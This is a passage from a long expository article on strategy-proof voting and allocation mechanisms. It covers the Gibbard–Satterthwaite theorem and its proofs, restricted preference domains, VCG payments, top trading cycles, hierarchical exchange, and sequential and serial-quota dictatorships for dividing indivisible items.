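Rules that use the whole ranking have the same problem. The Borda count with five outcomes gives five points for a first place, four for a second, and so on down to one for last. In *Misrepresentation of Preferences*, Bonanno gives an example with five voters in which c wins with 18 points, while a and b have 17 each. One voter's true ranking has a first, c second and b fourth. If she instead reports c fourth and b last, both drop to 16 points and a wins with 17.

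Giving one voter more weight removes only that voter's incentive to lie. Suppose three voters each name a first choice, and the outcome with the most points wins. Voter 1's choice earns 1.5 points, and the others' choices earn 1 point each. As Bonanno shows, voter 1 never gains by lying. If the other two agree, they outvote her whatever she reports, and if they disagree, her favourite wins if she votes truthfully. But when all three have different favourites, voter 2 can do better by voting for voter 3's favourite if he prefers it to voter 1's.

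### A proof for two voters and three outcomes

With two voters and three outcomes, a rule assigns a winner to each of 36 pairs of rankings, so there are 3³⁶ possible rules, or about 150 quadrillion. Bonanno calculates that about 282 billion of them respect unanimity, meaning that an outcome wins if both voters rank it first. Of these, only the two dictatorships are truthful.

The proof below adapts the one in *Another direct proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite Theorem* (Sen, 2001) and states it in terms of menus. A voter's menu is the set of outcomes her report can bring about. Under a truthful rule, an honest voter always gets her favourite outcome on her menu. The notation acb means the ranking with a first, c second and b third.

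1. The rule respects unanimity. Some pair of reports makes a win. If voter 1 switches from her report in that pair to any ranking with a first, a still wins, because it was on her menu. If voter 2 then does the same, a still wins, because it was on his.
2. When voter 1 ranks a first, voter 2's menu contains either a alone or all three outcomes. It must contain a, by step 1. Suppose it also contains b but not c. Then b wins if he reports cba, and a wins if he reports cab. Now let voter 1 report acb.
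   - Against cab, a still wins, because it was on her menu. So c is not on voter 2's menu now either, since he would have got it by reporting cab.
   - Against cba, the winner is therefore a or b. If it is a, voter 1 could have gained by switching to acb from her earlier report, which gave her b. If it is b, a voter 1 whose true ranking is acb gets her last choice, and she could have made c win by ranking it first. Either way, the rule is not truthful.
   
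   The same argument with b and c exchanged rules out a menu with a and c but not b.
3. Voter 2's menu is of the same kind for all of voter 1's reports. If it contains only a for one report with a first, voter 1 can always make a win, so a wins whenever she ranks it first. Suppose that his menu were nevertheless full when she ranks b first. Then if she reports bac and he ranks c first, c wins. That is her last choice, and she could have made a win. So his menu either always contains only her favourite, which makes her the dictator, or always contains everything, which makes him the dictator.

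The same steps work with more than three outcomes. Sen extends the result to more voters by merging voters 1 and 2 into a single voter whose ranking counts for both. The merged rule is still truthful, because if the pair could gain by lying together, one of them could gain by changing only their own reported ranking. If the theorem holds for one fewer voter, the merged rule has a dictator.

If the dictator is one of the other voters, say voter 3, she also dictates when voters 1 and 2 disagree. Suppose her favourite is a and the winner is b. Voter 1 could make a win by copying voter 2's ranking, so voter 1's ranking must place b at least as high as a. But if voter 2 had voter 1's ranking, a would win, and he could make b win by reporting his actual ranking. So voter 1's ranking must also place a at least as high as b. Rankings have no ties, so a and b are the same outcome.

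Suppose the merged voter is the dictator. Once the other voters' reports are fixed, the outcome depends only on the reports of voters 1 and 2, so by the two-voter result one of them is the dictator. It must be the same one whatever the others report. Otherwise, some other voter could switch the outcome between voter 1's favourite and voter 2's by changing her report, and she would sometimes have to lie to get the one she prefers.

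### Why two outcomes are different

The contradictions in steps 2 and 3 require a third outcome. Suppose there are only two outcomes, a and b, and a wins unless both voters vote for b. Voter 2's menu contains only a when voter 1 votes for a, and both outcomes when she votes for b. In step 3, voter 1 could avoid her last choice by making another outcome win, but here the only outcome she can force is a, which is her last choice if she wants b. The rule is truthful and has no dictator. Bonanno lists all 16 rules for two voters and two outcomes. The four that respect unanimity are the two dictatorships, this rule, and its mirror image, in which b wins unless both voters vote for a.

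Majority voting between two outcomes is truthful for any odd number of voters, because voting for the outcome one likes less can only help it win. But a series of majority votes among three outcomes is not truthful. If a committee votes on a against b and then on the winner against c, a member who likes a best may vote for b in the first round because she expects a to lose to c.

### Gibbard's theorem for game forms

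Nobody submits a ranking in that two-round vote, so the theorem about rankings does not cover it directly. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved a more general result about game forms. A game form specifies the strategies open to each player and the outcome of every combination of strategies, but not the players' preferences over the outcomes. Vlek, in *Allan Gibbard*, describes a dictator in this setting as a player who has, for every outcome, a strategy that produces it whatever the others do. Gibbard's theorem is that a game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator if every player has a dominant strategy whatever her preferences.

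Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem* notes that this includes elections in which voters grade the candidates. Suppose each voter gives each of three candidates between 0 and 10 points, and the highest total wins. A voter who likes a best and c least should give b 10 points if the contest is between b and c, but 0 if it is between a and b, so no single set of grades is best in both cases.

The general theorem follows from the one about rankings, because the revelation principle turns such a game form into a truthful voting rule:

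1. The voting rule can produce any outcome x of the game form. Start from strategies that lead to x, and switch the players one at a time to their dominant strategies for rankings with x first. Each could have had x by not switching, so the outcome is still x. The voting rule therefore has a dictator.
2. She is also a dictator of the game form. Suppose that she plays her dominant strategy for a ranking with x first, and the others could still bring about some other outcome y. Switching them one at a time to their dominant strategies for rankings with y first would leave y in place. But those are the strategies that determine the voting rule's winner for these rankings, and the dictator's favourite, x, would have to win.

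### How much restriction dictatorship survives

The theorem assumes that voters may have any ranking, but the proof uses very few. Sen's version requires only that for every ordered pair of outcomes a and b, some admissible ranking has a first and b second. With ten outcomes, 90 rankings are enough, so the theorem can hold even if most of the 3,628,800 possible rankings are implausible and we exclude them.

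Aswal, Chatterji and Sen (1999), in *Dictatorial Domains*, proved that even fewer admissible rankings are enough to force dictatorship. Two outcomes are connected if one admissible ranking puts them first and second and another puts the same two on top in the opposite order. A domain, or set of admissible rankings, is linked if the outcomes can be listed so that the second is connected to the first and each later one is connected to at least two before it. Truthful rules on a linked domain must be dictatorial. With ten outcomes, a linked domain needs at least 17 connected pairs, so it can have as few as 34 rankings.

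Some domains that are not linked also force dictatorship. Suppose four villages on a ring road must agree on the site of a clinic. Each voter ranks her favourite village first, then the others in the order she would reach them by driving from it either clockwise or anticlockwise. This allows only 8 of the 24 possible rankings, but Sato showed in 2010 that every truthful, unanimous rule is still dictatorial.

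Truthful voting without a dictator is possible if, for example, everyone who ranks some outcome a first must rank the same outcome b second. Let voter 1's favourite win unless it is a, in which case voter 2 chooses between a and b. If he chooses b, voter 1 gets her second choice, and no other report would have given her a. Single-peaked preferences, in which outcomes lie on a line and voters prefer those nearer their ideal, meet this condition when a is the outcome at either end of the line and b is its neighbour.

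Panda, Pramanik and Saxena (2026, first posted in 2025), in *Local Strategy-proofness and Dictatorship*, weaken truthfulness instead, by considering only small lies. A rule is locally strategy-proof if no voter can gain by reporting her true ranking with two adjacent outcomes swapped. On the ring road, every rule is locally strategy-proof, since no two of the eight rankings differ by one such swap. But when all rankings are admissible, even this weak requirement, together with unanimity, forces dictatorship.

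Panda and colleagues prove that a domain on which local strategy-proofness and unanimity force dictatorship must have two properties:

- One can get from any admissible ranking to any other through a series of single swaps without leaving the domain.
- Starting from any admissible ranking, one can reach at least two different new favourites by making swaps that keep the old favourite in first place, followed by one swap that replaces it.

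Single-peaked rankings lack the second property, because when a voter's favourite is at the end of the line, only the neighbouring outcome can rank second. Adding single-dipped rankings, in which voters have a least favourite point on the line and prefer outcomes further from it, allows one end to rank first and the other second, which restores the dictatorship result.

The two properties are also sufficient on domains where every unanimous, locally strategy-proof rule depends only on the voters' favourites. It is not known whether the properties alone guarantee this. On any domain with both properties, however, every fully truthful, unanimous rule is dictatorial. Nobody has yet found a condition that identifies exactly the domains on which truthful, unanimous rules must be dictatorial.

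### Choosing a ranking instead of a winner

Arrow's theorem, which Gibbard used in his original proof, concerns rules that combine individual rankings into a group ranking. A hiring committee, for example, may need to rank all the applicants in case its first choice declines. Suppose the group always ranks x above y if everybody does, and its order of x and y depends only on how individuals order those two. If there are at least three outcomes and individuals can rank them in any order, there must be one person whose ranking is always the group's. Bonifacio (2026), in *Dictatorial profiles*, gives a new short proof.

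Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, replaces this independence condition with truthfulness. Truthfulness depends on how voters compare group rankings, so he assumes that each voter wants the group ranking to disagree with her own on as few pairs of outcomes as possible. He proves that no truthful rule can treat all voters alike and also respect unanimous comparisons if there are at least five outcomes and an even number of voters, or four outcomes and a number of voters divisible by four.

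Lederer used a SAT solver to prove the smallest cases (two voters with five outcomes, and four voters with four outcomes), then extended them by induction. The shortest proof he found of a base case involves about 200 combinations of rankings, so he also verified the theorem with the proof assistant Isabelle.

The conclusion is weaker than dictatorship, because some truthful rules respect unanimous comparisons and have no dictator, although they treat voters unequally. It also seems to depend on the number of voters being even, since the solver found rules with all the required properties for four outcomes and three or five voters.

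### Why payments change the result

If voters can pay, an outcome consists of a decision and a list of payments. Not every ranking of these outcomes is possible, because everyone prefers to pay less. Economists usually assume that preferences are linear in money, so voter i, who values decision a at vᵢ(a) and pays p, has utility vᵢ(a) − p.

On this assumption, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism is truthful without being dictatorial. It chooses the decision with the highest total reported value, and each agent pays the amount by which her report reduces the total value for the others. Suppose that a city is choosing between a park, a school and an opera house:

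| | Park | School | Opera house | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Resident 2 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Resident 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 9 | |

The city builds the school. Without resident 2, it would have built the park, because the other two residents value the park at 9 in total and the school at 5. So resident 2 pays the difference, 4. Resident 1 could get the park by claiming to value it at more than 11, but she would then have to pay 11 for a park worth 9 to her.

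In general, an agent's payoff is everyone's total value for the decision, minus the highest total the others could have had without her. She cannot change the amount subtracted, and if she reports honestly, the mechanism maximises her true value plus the values the others report. The second-price auction is the special case in which the decision is who gets an item.

Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that truthful mechanisms with payments still have to take a particular form. As Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, state the theorem, suppose that there are at least three possible decisions, that the mechanism sometimes chooses each of them, and that agents may attach any values to them. Then it must choose a decision a that maximises

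Σᵢ λᵢ vᵢ(a) − κ(a),

where the weights λᵢ are non-negative and not all zero, and κ(a) is a fixed handicap for decision a. A dictatorship gives all the weight to one agent and sets the handicaps to zero, while the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism gives everyone equal weight. Payments therefore allow a compromise between agents because they make it costly to exaggerate. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) extends the theorem to some preferences that are not linear in money, with willingness to pay in place of value.

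The theorem also depends on unrestricted preferences. Mishra and Sen give an example with two agents, three decisions and values between 0 and 1 in which a truthful mechanism does not have Roberts' form. They prove that the theorem still holds under such bounds if the mechanism is neutral, in which case the handicaps disappear. But auctions restrict preferences much more, because bidders usually do not care which of their rivals wins an item.

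### Allocation is not a vote

The same indifference separates allocation from voting. Suppose two agents are to receive one house each. If both want house a, agent 1 gets it, and if both want house b, agent 2 gets it. If they want different houses, each gets the one she wants. Neither agent can gain by lying, and neither always gets the house she wants. In effect, agent 1 owns a, agent 2 owns b, and they swap if both would like to.

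Like majority voting, this example has only two possible outcomes, so the theorem does not apply. We therefore add a third house, c, and give agent 1 priority for a and agent 2 priority for b and c. Each agent gets their favourite house unless both want the same one, in which case the agent with priority gets it and the other gets their second choice. If agent 2 reports a as his favourite, agent 1's menu contains all three houses. If he reports b or c, her menu contains the other two. Each agent always gets their favourite house on their own menu, so the rule is truthful.

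There are now six allocations, and the rule can produce all of them. The theorem would apply if agents could have any of the 720 strict rankings of these allocations. But an agent who cares only about her own house can't have a strict ranking, because she is indifferent between any two allocations that give her the same house. She can have only six preferences, all with ties.

Root and Ahn (2020) treat voting and allocation in a single model in *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms*. Each agent receives an object and cares only about her own, and a constraint determines which combinations of objects the agents can receive. Voting is the case where everyone must receive the same object, and house allocation is the case where no two agents may receive the same one.

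For two agents, Root and Ahn describe all the truthful and Pareto-efficient mechanisms. If the agents' favourite objects are compatible, each agent gets her favourite. If not, the mechanism selects a winner, who gets her favourite, and the other agent gets the object she likes best among those compatible with it. The winner may differ from one incompatible pair of favourites to another, but if an agent has the same favourite in two such pairs, the winner must be the same in both.

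When two voters choose among three outcomes, this restriction connects every clash to every other. For example, (a, b) must have the same winner as (a, c), which must have the same winner as (b, c). A single agent therefore wins them all, as in the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Clashes over different houses have no such connection:

| Problem for two agents | Clashes | Truthful and efficient mechanisms |
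|---|---|---|
| Vote on two outcomes | (a, b), (b, a) | 4, including 2 dictatorships |
| Vote on three outcomes | All six pairs of different outcomes | 2, both dictatorships |
| Two houses | (a, a), (b, b) | 4, including 2 serial dictatorships |
| Three houses | (a, a), (b, b), (c, c) | 8, including 2 serial dictatorships |

Many real problems combine a vote with an allocation. Heirs might divide the furniture and decide whether to keep, rent out or sell the house. Moreno and Moscoso (2010), in *Strategy-Proof Allocation Mechanisms for Economies with Public Goods*, prove that a truthful mechanism that can produce at least three different common decisions is dictatorial, even if it also hands out private goods. The dictator gets the best combination of common decision and private goods that the mechanism can give her. The theorem assumes that an agent's view of the common decision may depend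 on which private goods she receives, as when an heir wants to keep the house only if she gets the piano.

Without a common decision, the theorem does not apply, and Moreno and Moscoso give an example of a truthful mechanism with no dictator. Three people share three units of flour, which they can turn into bread one for one. Their budgets are

1 + m₂ − m₃, 1 + m₃ − m₁ and 1 + m₁ − m₂,

where mᵢ is 0 or 1, depending on a minor detail of agent i's report. Each receives the mix of flour and bread that she likes best within her budget. Nobody can affect her own budget, so nobody gains by lying. The budgets always add up to three units, and the result is Pareto-efficient if everyone prefers more to less. The mechanism is bossy, however, because agents can change one another's budgets without changing what they get themselves.

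If agents can receive several indivisible items, the winner of one clash again determines the winner of others. Suppose there are two items, a and b, and both agents want only a. The winner must be the same when agent 1 wants only a and agent 2 wants both items, and the same again when both agents want both items. Similar steps show that this agent also wins when both want only b. One agent therefore wins every clash. But this argument assumes that agents may rank bundles in any order, even preferring one item to both. Additive valuations do not allow every ranking, so they require a separate theorem.

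## Allocation that is both truthful and efficient

Many mechanisms are both truthful and Pareto-efficient when each agent receives exactly one item, and some of them use ownership rights instead of a fixed order of choice. Most of these alternatives to dictatorship are no longer both truthful and efficient when agents can receive several items.

### One item per agent

Suppose three students live in single dormitory rooms, agent 1 in a, agent 2 in b and agent 3 in c. They want to reallocate the rooms, and they rank them as follows:

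| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | c | b | a |
| Agent 2 | c | a | b |
| Agent 3 | b | c | a |

One option is to ignore who lives where and use a serial dictatorship. If the agents choose in the order 1, 2, 3, then agent 1 takes c, agent 2 takes a and agent 3 gets b. The mechanism is truthful for the same reason as the heirs' procedure. It is efficient because agent 1 gets her favorite room, and each later agent could do better only by taking a room from someone who chose earlier.

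Top trading cycles starts from the current rooms instead, with each agent pointing to the owner of her favourite. Agents 1 and 2 both point to agent 3, who points to agent 2. Agents 2 and 3 form a circle, so they swap rooms and leave, and agent 1 keeps a. The two mechanisms offer the agents very different menus:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship: menu | a, b, c | a, b | b |
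| Serial dictatorship: room received | c | a | b |
| Top trading cycles: menu | a | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| Top trading cycles: room received | a | c | b |

Under top trading cycles, agent 2 could keep b, swap with agent 3 to get c, or point to agent 1 and get a through a three-way trade. Agent 1 has no such choice, because nobody wants her room.

Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published this algorithm in 1974 and credited it to David Gale. Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that it is truthful. The main reason is that an agent loses nothing by waiting. If an owner points to her, directly or through a chain of others, any circle that includes him must also include her, so he cannot leave before she does. Any room she could get now will therefore still be available in the next round. Her report also has no effect on the circles that form while she waits, so she may as well point to her favourite remaining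 room.

An owner never ends up with a room she likes less than her own, because she can always point to herself. A serial dictatorship doesn't guarantee this. Agent 1 would have taken c even if agent 3 had wanted to stay there.

### What neutrality rules out

Top trading cycles is not neutral. If all three agents swap the names a and c in their rankings, agent 1 ranks her own room first and keeps it, but a neutral mechanism would have to assign her c.

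Svensson (1999) proved in *Strategy-proof allocation of indivisible goods* that when each agent receives one item, a mechanism is truthful, neutral and non-bossy if and only if it is a serial dictatorship. He did not need to assume efficiency, which follows from the other conditions.

The proof relies on a property called monotonicity. Suppose an agent changes her report without moving any item above the one she received. That item was the best on her menu according to her old report and is still the best according to the new one, so a truthful mechanism gives it to her again. If the mechanism is also non-bossy, nobody else's item changes either. With three agents and three items, the rest of the argument is short:

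1. Let all three agents submit the ranking a, b, c, and number them so that agent 1 gets a, agent 2 gets b and agent 3 gets c. By neutrality, whenever they all submit the same ranking, agent 1 gets the first item on it, agent 2 the second and agent 3 the third.
2. Now take any other reports, such as those of the students. A serial dictatorship in the order 1, 2, 3 would give them c, a and b. By step 1, the mechanism would also produce this allocation if all three submitted the ranking c, a, b.
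3. Replace these identical rankings with the students' actual reports, one at a time. An agent in a serial dictatorship prefers only items that earlier agents have taken, and the common ranking already puts those above hers. So nobody moves an item above her own, and by monotonicity the allocation stays the same.

This result depends mainly on neutrality. Neutrality is a natural requirement if the students are all new to the dormitory, but much less so if some of them already live there, or if a school gives priority to children who live nearby, because then the organiser has a reason to treat a particular agent's claim to a particular item differently. Svensson also showed that when agents already own the items and have strict preferences, top trading cycles is the only truthful and efficient mechanism that guarantees nobody ends up worse off than she started.

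### Owners, heirs and brokers

Ownership can also be useful when nobody owns anything to begin with, because the organiser can assign ownership rights as part of the mechanism. Pápai (2000), in *Strategyproof Assignment by Hierarchical Exchange*, studied a large class of such mechanisms. An agent may start with several items, one or none, and agents trade as in top trading cycles. When an agent leaves with one item, rules set in advance determine who inherits any others she owned. Pycia and Ünver (2017), in *Incentive compatible allocation and exchange of discrete resources*, restate the condition on these rules as a requirement that an agent who owns an item must continue to own it until she or the item leaves.

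Suppose the organiser gives a and b to agent 1 and c to agent 2, and names agent 3 as agent 1's heir. Under the students' rankings, agent 2 keeps c, agent 1 then takes b, and agent 3 inherits a. If agent 2 had liked a best, he could have traded c for it, since agent 1 wants c. A serial dictatorship is the extreme case in which one agent owns everything and a single heir inherits whatever she leaves.

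Hierarchical exchange mechanisms are efficient and group strategy-proof, meaning no group of agents can misreport together so that at least one gains and none loses. Pápai showed that when each agent receives one item and preferences are strict, a mechanism is group strategy-proof exactly when it is truthful and non-bossy.

Even so, agents may be able to gain by swapping items afterwards. Suppose that in a serial dictatorship agent 1 likes a best, agents 2 and 3 both like b best, and agent 2's second choice is c. If everyone is honest, they get a, b and c respectively. But if agent 1 takes b, agent 2 takes c and agent 3 is left with a. Agents 1 and 3 can then swap, so agent 1 still gets a, and agent 3 gets b instead of c.

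No efficient and group strategy-proof mechanism can rule out every deal in which two people lie about their preferences and then swap the items they receive, so that at least one gains and neither loses. Pápai's reallocation-proofness condition rules out only the deals in which neither person could have changed her own item by lying alone. Hierarchical exchange mechanisms are the only efficient and group strategy-proof mechanisms that meet this condition.

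Without this condition, an agent can have one more role, which Pycia and Ünver call a broker. A broker can trade the item she controls but cannot keep it while other agents remain. Suppose agent 1 is the broker of a, while agents 2 and 3 own b and c. If all three rank the items a, b, c in that order, agent 1 has to point to b, so she trades with agent 2, who gets a, and agent 3 keeps c. If agent 1's second choice is c, she trades with agent 3 instead. So when everybody wants a most, agent 1 gets her second choice, and that choice determines who gets a.

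At most one agent can be a broker at a time, and she cannot control any other item. Conditions on how control passes between rounds ensure that the set of items an agent could obtain never shrinks while she waits. Pycia and Ünver call the resulting mechanisms trading cycles and prove that they are the only efficient and group strategy-proof ones. The hardest step in the proof is to show that, in every such mechanism, each item has either an owner, who gets it whenever she ranks it first, or a broker. In one of Pycia and Ünver's examples, a mechanism with a broker is more equitable than any hierarchical exchange.

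However, ownership does not make new efficient allocations possible. Bade (2014), in *Pareto-optimal assignments by hierarchical exchange*, proved that any hierarchical exchange mechanism can reach any efficient allocation if the organiser reassigns the agents' roles. For example, a serial dictatorship in the order 2, 3, 1 would have given the students the same rooms as top trading cycles. But the organiser has to assign the roles before seeing the rankings, and at that point an owner has a guarantee that somebody late in the order does not.

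### Several items per agent

If agents can receive any number of items, a dictator can take whatever bundle she likes. A serial dictatorship fixes the whole order in which agents choose, while a sequential dictatorship fixes only the first agent, and the bundles that agents take can determine who chooses next. For example, three heirs might agree that heir 2 chooses second if heir 1 takes the piano, and that heir 3 chooses second otherwise. With two agents, the two kinds are the same. Under either kind, the first agent takes every item if she wants them all.

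In *Strategyproof and Nonbossy Multiple Assignments*, Pápai (2001) assumed that agents may rank bundles in any strict order and that the organiser may leave items unassigned. Under these assumptions, a mechanism is truthful, non-bossy and able to produce every allocation if and only if it is a sequential dictatorship.

The last condition, citizen sovereignty, implies efficiency when combined with the other two, though it seems weaker on its own. Suppose the mechanism produced an allocation x when everybody would be at least as happy with another allocation y and somebody would be happier. Let each agent report her bundle in y as her favourite and her bundle in x, if different, as her second choice. By monotonicity, the mechanism would still produce x. But by citizen sovereignty, the mechanism produces y for some reports, and by monotonicity, switching from those reports to the new ones should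 leave y in place, which is a contradiction.

Pápai (1996), in *Dominant Strategy Implementation on Private Goods Domains with Indivisibilities*, a doctoral thesis, contains a proof that the first agent must be a dictator. In outline:

1. Suppose that every agent's first choice is to get all the items and her second choice is to get none. Efficiency then requires the mechanism to give everything to one agent. Call her agent 1.
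2. Suppose that agent 2 could change this by changing his report. He cannot get everything that way, or he would lie. If he still got nothing, non-bossiness would mean that agent 1 kept everything. So he would have to get some smaller bundle p.
3. Now suppose his true ranking is everything, then p, then nothing. If he reports this while the others' rankings stay the same, efficiency still requires somebody to get everything. If he does, he would have made this report in step 1. If somebody else does, he gets nothing, although he could have got p. Either way, the mechanism is not truthful.
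4. A longer argument shows that the other agents cannot take the items from agent 1 by changing their reports together. So she can always get everything.
5. Suppose her first choice is a smaller bundle and her second is everything. If she got everything, the organiser could make her happier by taking the unwanted items away, and nobody else would lose. So efficiency requires that she get her first choice. She can therefore get any bundle she wants, whatever the others report.

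The remaining agents then divide what is left. By non-bossiness, agent 1's report affects them only through the bundle she took. They therefore face a smaller mechanism with the same properties, which has its own dictator. Which agent that is may depend on agent 1's bundle.

The proof uses some strange preferences, such as those of an agent who would rather have nothing than one of two items. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2018), in *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments*, point out that Pápai's theorem does not assume that agents prefer more to less. If agents do prefer more, the swap rule for two houses also lets two agents divide two items without a dictator. The result is efficient because, apart from a swap, the only way to improve one agent's bundle is to leave the other with nothing. Pápai also found non-dictatorial mechanisms with all three properties for two restricted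 sets of preferences, one in which items are complements and one in which they are substitutes.

Restricting preferences does not always help, though. Ehlers and Klaus (2003, *Coalitional strategy-proof and resource-monotonic solutions for multiple assignment problems*) obtained sequential dictatorships with smaller sets of preferences than Pápai's. Hatfield (2009, *Strategy-proof, efficient, and nonbossy quota allocations*) obtained them when each agent must receive a fixed number of items and has responsive preferences, meaning that replacing an item in her bundle with one she likes better always improves the bundle. Additive valuations satisfy this condition. Klaus and Miyagawa (2001) instead added conditions on what happens when the group of agents changes. The table compares the four theorems and draws partly on the survey in Kratz (2014, *Overlapping Multiple Assignments*).

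| | Preferences and possible allocations | Conditions on the mechanism | Result | What narrows it to a serial dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pápai, 2001 | Any strict ranking of bundles; items may stay unassigned | Truthful, non-bossy, can produce every allocation | Sequential dictatorship | A stronger form of non-bossiness |
| Klaus and Miyagawa | Strict rankings of bundles | Truthful, efficient, and either consistent or population-monotonic | Serial dictatorship | Already serial |
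| Ehlers and Klaus | Smaller sets of strict rankings; items may stay unassigned | Group strategy-proof, efficient | Sequential dictatorship | Resource-monotonicity |
| Hatfield | Responsive preferences; each agent fills a quota exactly | Truthful, non-bossy, efficient | Sequential dictatorship | Neutrality |

Consistency means that if some agents leave with their bundles and the organiser runs the mechanism again for the others, the others get the same bundles. This implies non-bossiness, since the agents who stay face the same problem whenever the one who leaves takes the same bundle. Population-monotonicity means that when an agent joins or leaves, the change does not help some of the others while hurting another. Both conditions are reasonable for an organiser who uses the same mechanism for many groups, but they matter little in a single division among a fixed set of heirs.

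Resource-monotonicity means that nobody loses when more items become available. This can be hard to satisfy. For example, if agent 1 wants a lamp only with its shade, agent 2 can have the lamp while the shade is missing but loses it when the shade becomes available. Kratz shows that no efficient mechanism is resource-monotonic if agents may have any strict ranking of bundles, so this part of Ehlers and Klaus's result depends on the narrower range of preferences they assume.

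Neutrality is enough in Hatfield's setting because every agent receives a fixed number of items. In Pápai's setting, who chooses next could depend on how many items the first agent took, and the mechanism would still be neutral. Pápai's stronger form of non-bossiness excludes such mechanisms. It requires that an agent's change of report affect nobody else if she gains only items that nobody had and gives up only items that then remain unassigned. An heir therefore could not decide who chooses next by taking or leaving a rug that nobody else wants.

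### Why ownership stops working

Hatfield's result requires quotas larger than one, since top trading cycles meets all his conditions when each agent receives one item. Two items each are enough to cause trouble. Suppose agent 1 owns a and b, agent 2 owns c and d, and their values are additive:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Each agent starts with items worth a total of 5 to them. Agent 1 wants c, and agent 2 would accept either a or b for it. If agent 2 gets b, agent 1 ends up with 7 and agent 2 with 6. If agent 2 gets a, agent 1 ends up with 6 and agent 2 with 7. Both trades are efficient, and no other efficient allocation leaves each agent with at least 5.

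If the mechanism picks the trade for b, agent 2 can claim that c is worth 2 to him and b only 1. Trading c for b would make him worse off according to his report, so a mechanism that protects owners has to give him a. If it picks the trade for a, agent 1 can claim that a is worth 4 to her and c only 3, and the mechanism has to let her keep a. So no truthful and efficient mechanism can guarantee both owners at least the value of what they started with. Two owners with one item each have only one possible trade, so they cannot bargain over its terms this way.

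*Balanced Exchange in a Multi-Unit Shapley-Scarf Market* reports a similar result for markets in which each agent owns several identical units of her own good, such as hours of her time. It also identifies the numbers of units for which truthfulness, efficiency and protection of owners are compatible, and proves that only a version of top trading cycles provides all three in those cases.

### Is non-bossiness a reasonable requirement?

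Mark Satterthwaite and Hugo Sonnenschein introduced non-bossiness in 1981. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not need it because all voters receive the same outcome, so with strict rankings, a voter who changes the outcome for others also changes it for herself. In allocation, non-bossiness rules out many mechanisms.

For example, suppose three agents can apply for a bicycle, which some of them may not want. Agent 3 gets it only if neither of the others wants it. If agents 1 and 2 both want it, agent 1 gets it if agent 3 also asked for it, and agent 2 gets it otherwise. If only one of those two wants it, that agent gets it. This mechanism is truthful and efficient, and it has no dictator. But it is bossy, since agent 3 can change which of the others gets the bicycle without affecting what he gets himself.

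The example also shows why people object to bossy mechanisms. Agents 1 and 2 could each gain by paying agent 3 to make a particular report. Pápai argues that designers want truthfulness because it makes outcomes predictable, and that bossiness undermines this predictability because a bossy agent is indifferent between several reports. Agents do sometimes coordinate; Pycia and Ünver note that transplant centres and doctors occasionally game the medical system on behalf of their patients. Non-bossiness is a natural requirement if an organiser is worried about agents coordinating.

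However, no agent can gain by being bossy on her own, and Pápai acknowledges that the condition does more than prevent individual lies. The condition also rules out deferred acceptance, the school-matching algorithm. Suppose three schools, a, b and c, have one place each. Applicant 1 prefers b to a, applicant 2 prefers a to b, and applicant 3 likes a best and c second. School a ranks applicant 1 first, applicant 3 second and applicant 2 third, while school b ranks applicant 2 above applicant 1.

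Applicants 2 and 3 both apply to a, which rejects applicant 2. Applicant 2 then applies to b, which accepts him and rejects applicant 1. Applicant 1 applies to a, which now rejects applicant 3, who ends up at c. If applicant 3 had ranked c first, she would still have ended up there, and the other two would have got their favourite schools. So deferred acceptance is bossy as well as inefficient, but it is truthful and respects the schools' priorities, which may matter more to a school authority.

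With only two agents, every efficient mechanism is non-bossy. If agent 1 could change agent 2's bundle without changing her own, agent 2 would prefer one of the two bundles, and the allocation with the other would be inefficient. An efficient mechanism can therefore avoid Pápai's theorem by being bossy only if there are at least three agents.

Most of these theorems assume strict preferences. Lars Ehlers showed in 2002 that if agents may be indifferent between items, no mechanism for allocating one item to each agent is both efficient and group strategy-proof.

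### Quotas and efficiency

If everybody wants every item, an organiser can set quotas to stop the first agent from taking them all. In a serial-quota mechanism, agents choose in a fixed order, and each can take up to a preset number of items. The mechanism is truthful because each agent does best by taking her favourite bundle within her quota. It is also neutral and, with strict preferences, non-bossy.

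*Strategyproof multiple assignment using quotas* (Pápai, 2000) introduced these mechanisms and studied which are efficient. If agents may have any strict preferences under which extra items are always welcome, efficiency requires very unequal quotas. As Babaioff and Manaker Morag summarise the result, a serial-quota mechanism is efficient if and only if it always hands out every item and every agent after the first has a quota of 0 or 1.

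Larger quotas can make the allocation inefficient. In the earlier example, agent 1 values the three items at 11, 10 and 10, and agent 2 values them at 10, 1 and 1. When agent 1 picks one item and agent 2 gets the other two, both would rather swap bundles. The same can happen whenever a later agent has a quota of two or more, since an earlier agent may prefer two of the later agent's items to one of her own, while he prefers her one item to those two.

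No such trade is possible when every agent after the first has a quota of 0 or 1. Suppose agent 1 picks k items. In any allocation that harms nobody, everyone who had an item must still have at least one, so agent 1 can have at most k. She already has her favourite bundle of that size, so she must keep it. The others then have at most one item each, as in a serial dictatorship, and cannot all agree to trade.

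Pápai proved that these are the only efficient mechanisms that are also truthful, neutral and non-bossy when agents can have any strict preferences of this kind. The result changes if every agent prefers any larger number of items to any smaller number, whichever items they are. Nobody would then give up two items for one, and any quotas that use up all the items are efficient. But agent 2 in the example does not have such preferences, and neither does anyone who values one painting above two chairs. (Serial-quota mechanisms remain the only truthful, neutral and non-bossy ones for strict additive valuations even without the efficiency requirement, but then the organiser can choose the quotas freely.)

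In the example, agent 2 is worse off under efficient quotas. When agent 1 picks two items instead of one, she gets a value of 21, while agent 2's value falls from 2 to 1. The imbalance can become extreme with more items. If five agents divide 1,000 items, an efficient serial-quota mechanism must let the first agent pick at least 996.

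## Truthful allocation of indivisible items when efficiency is not required

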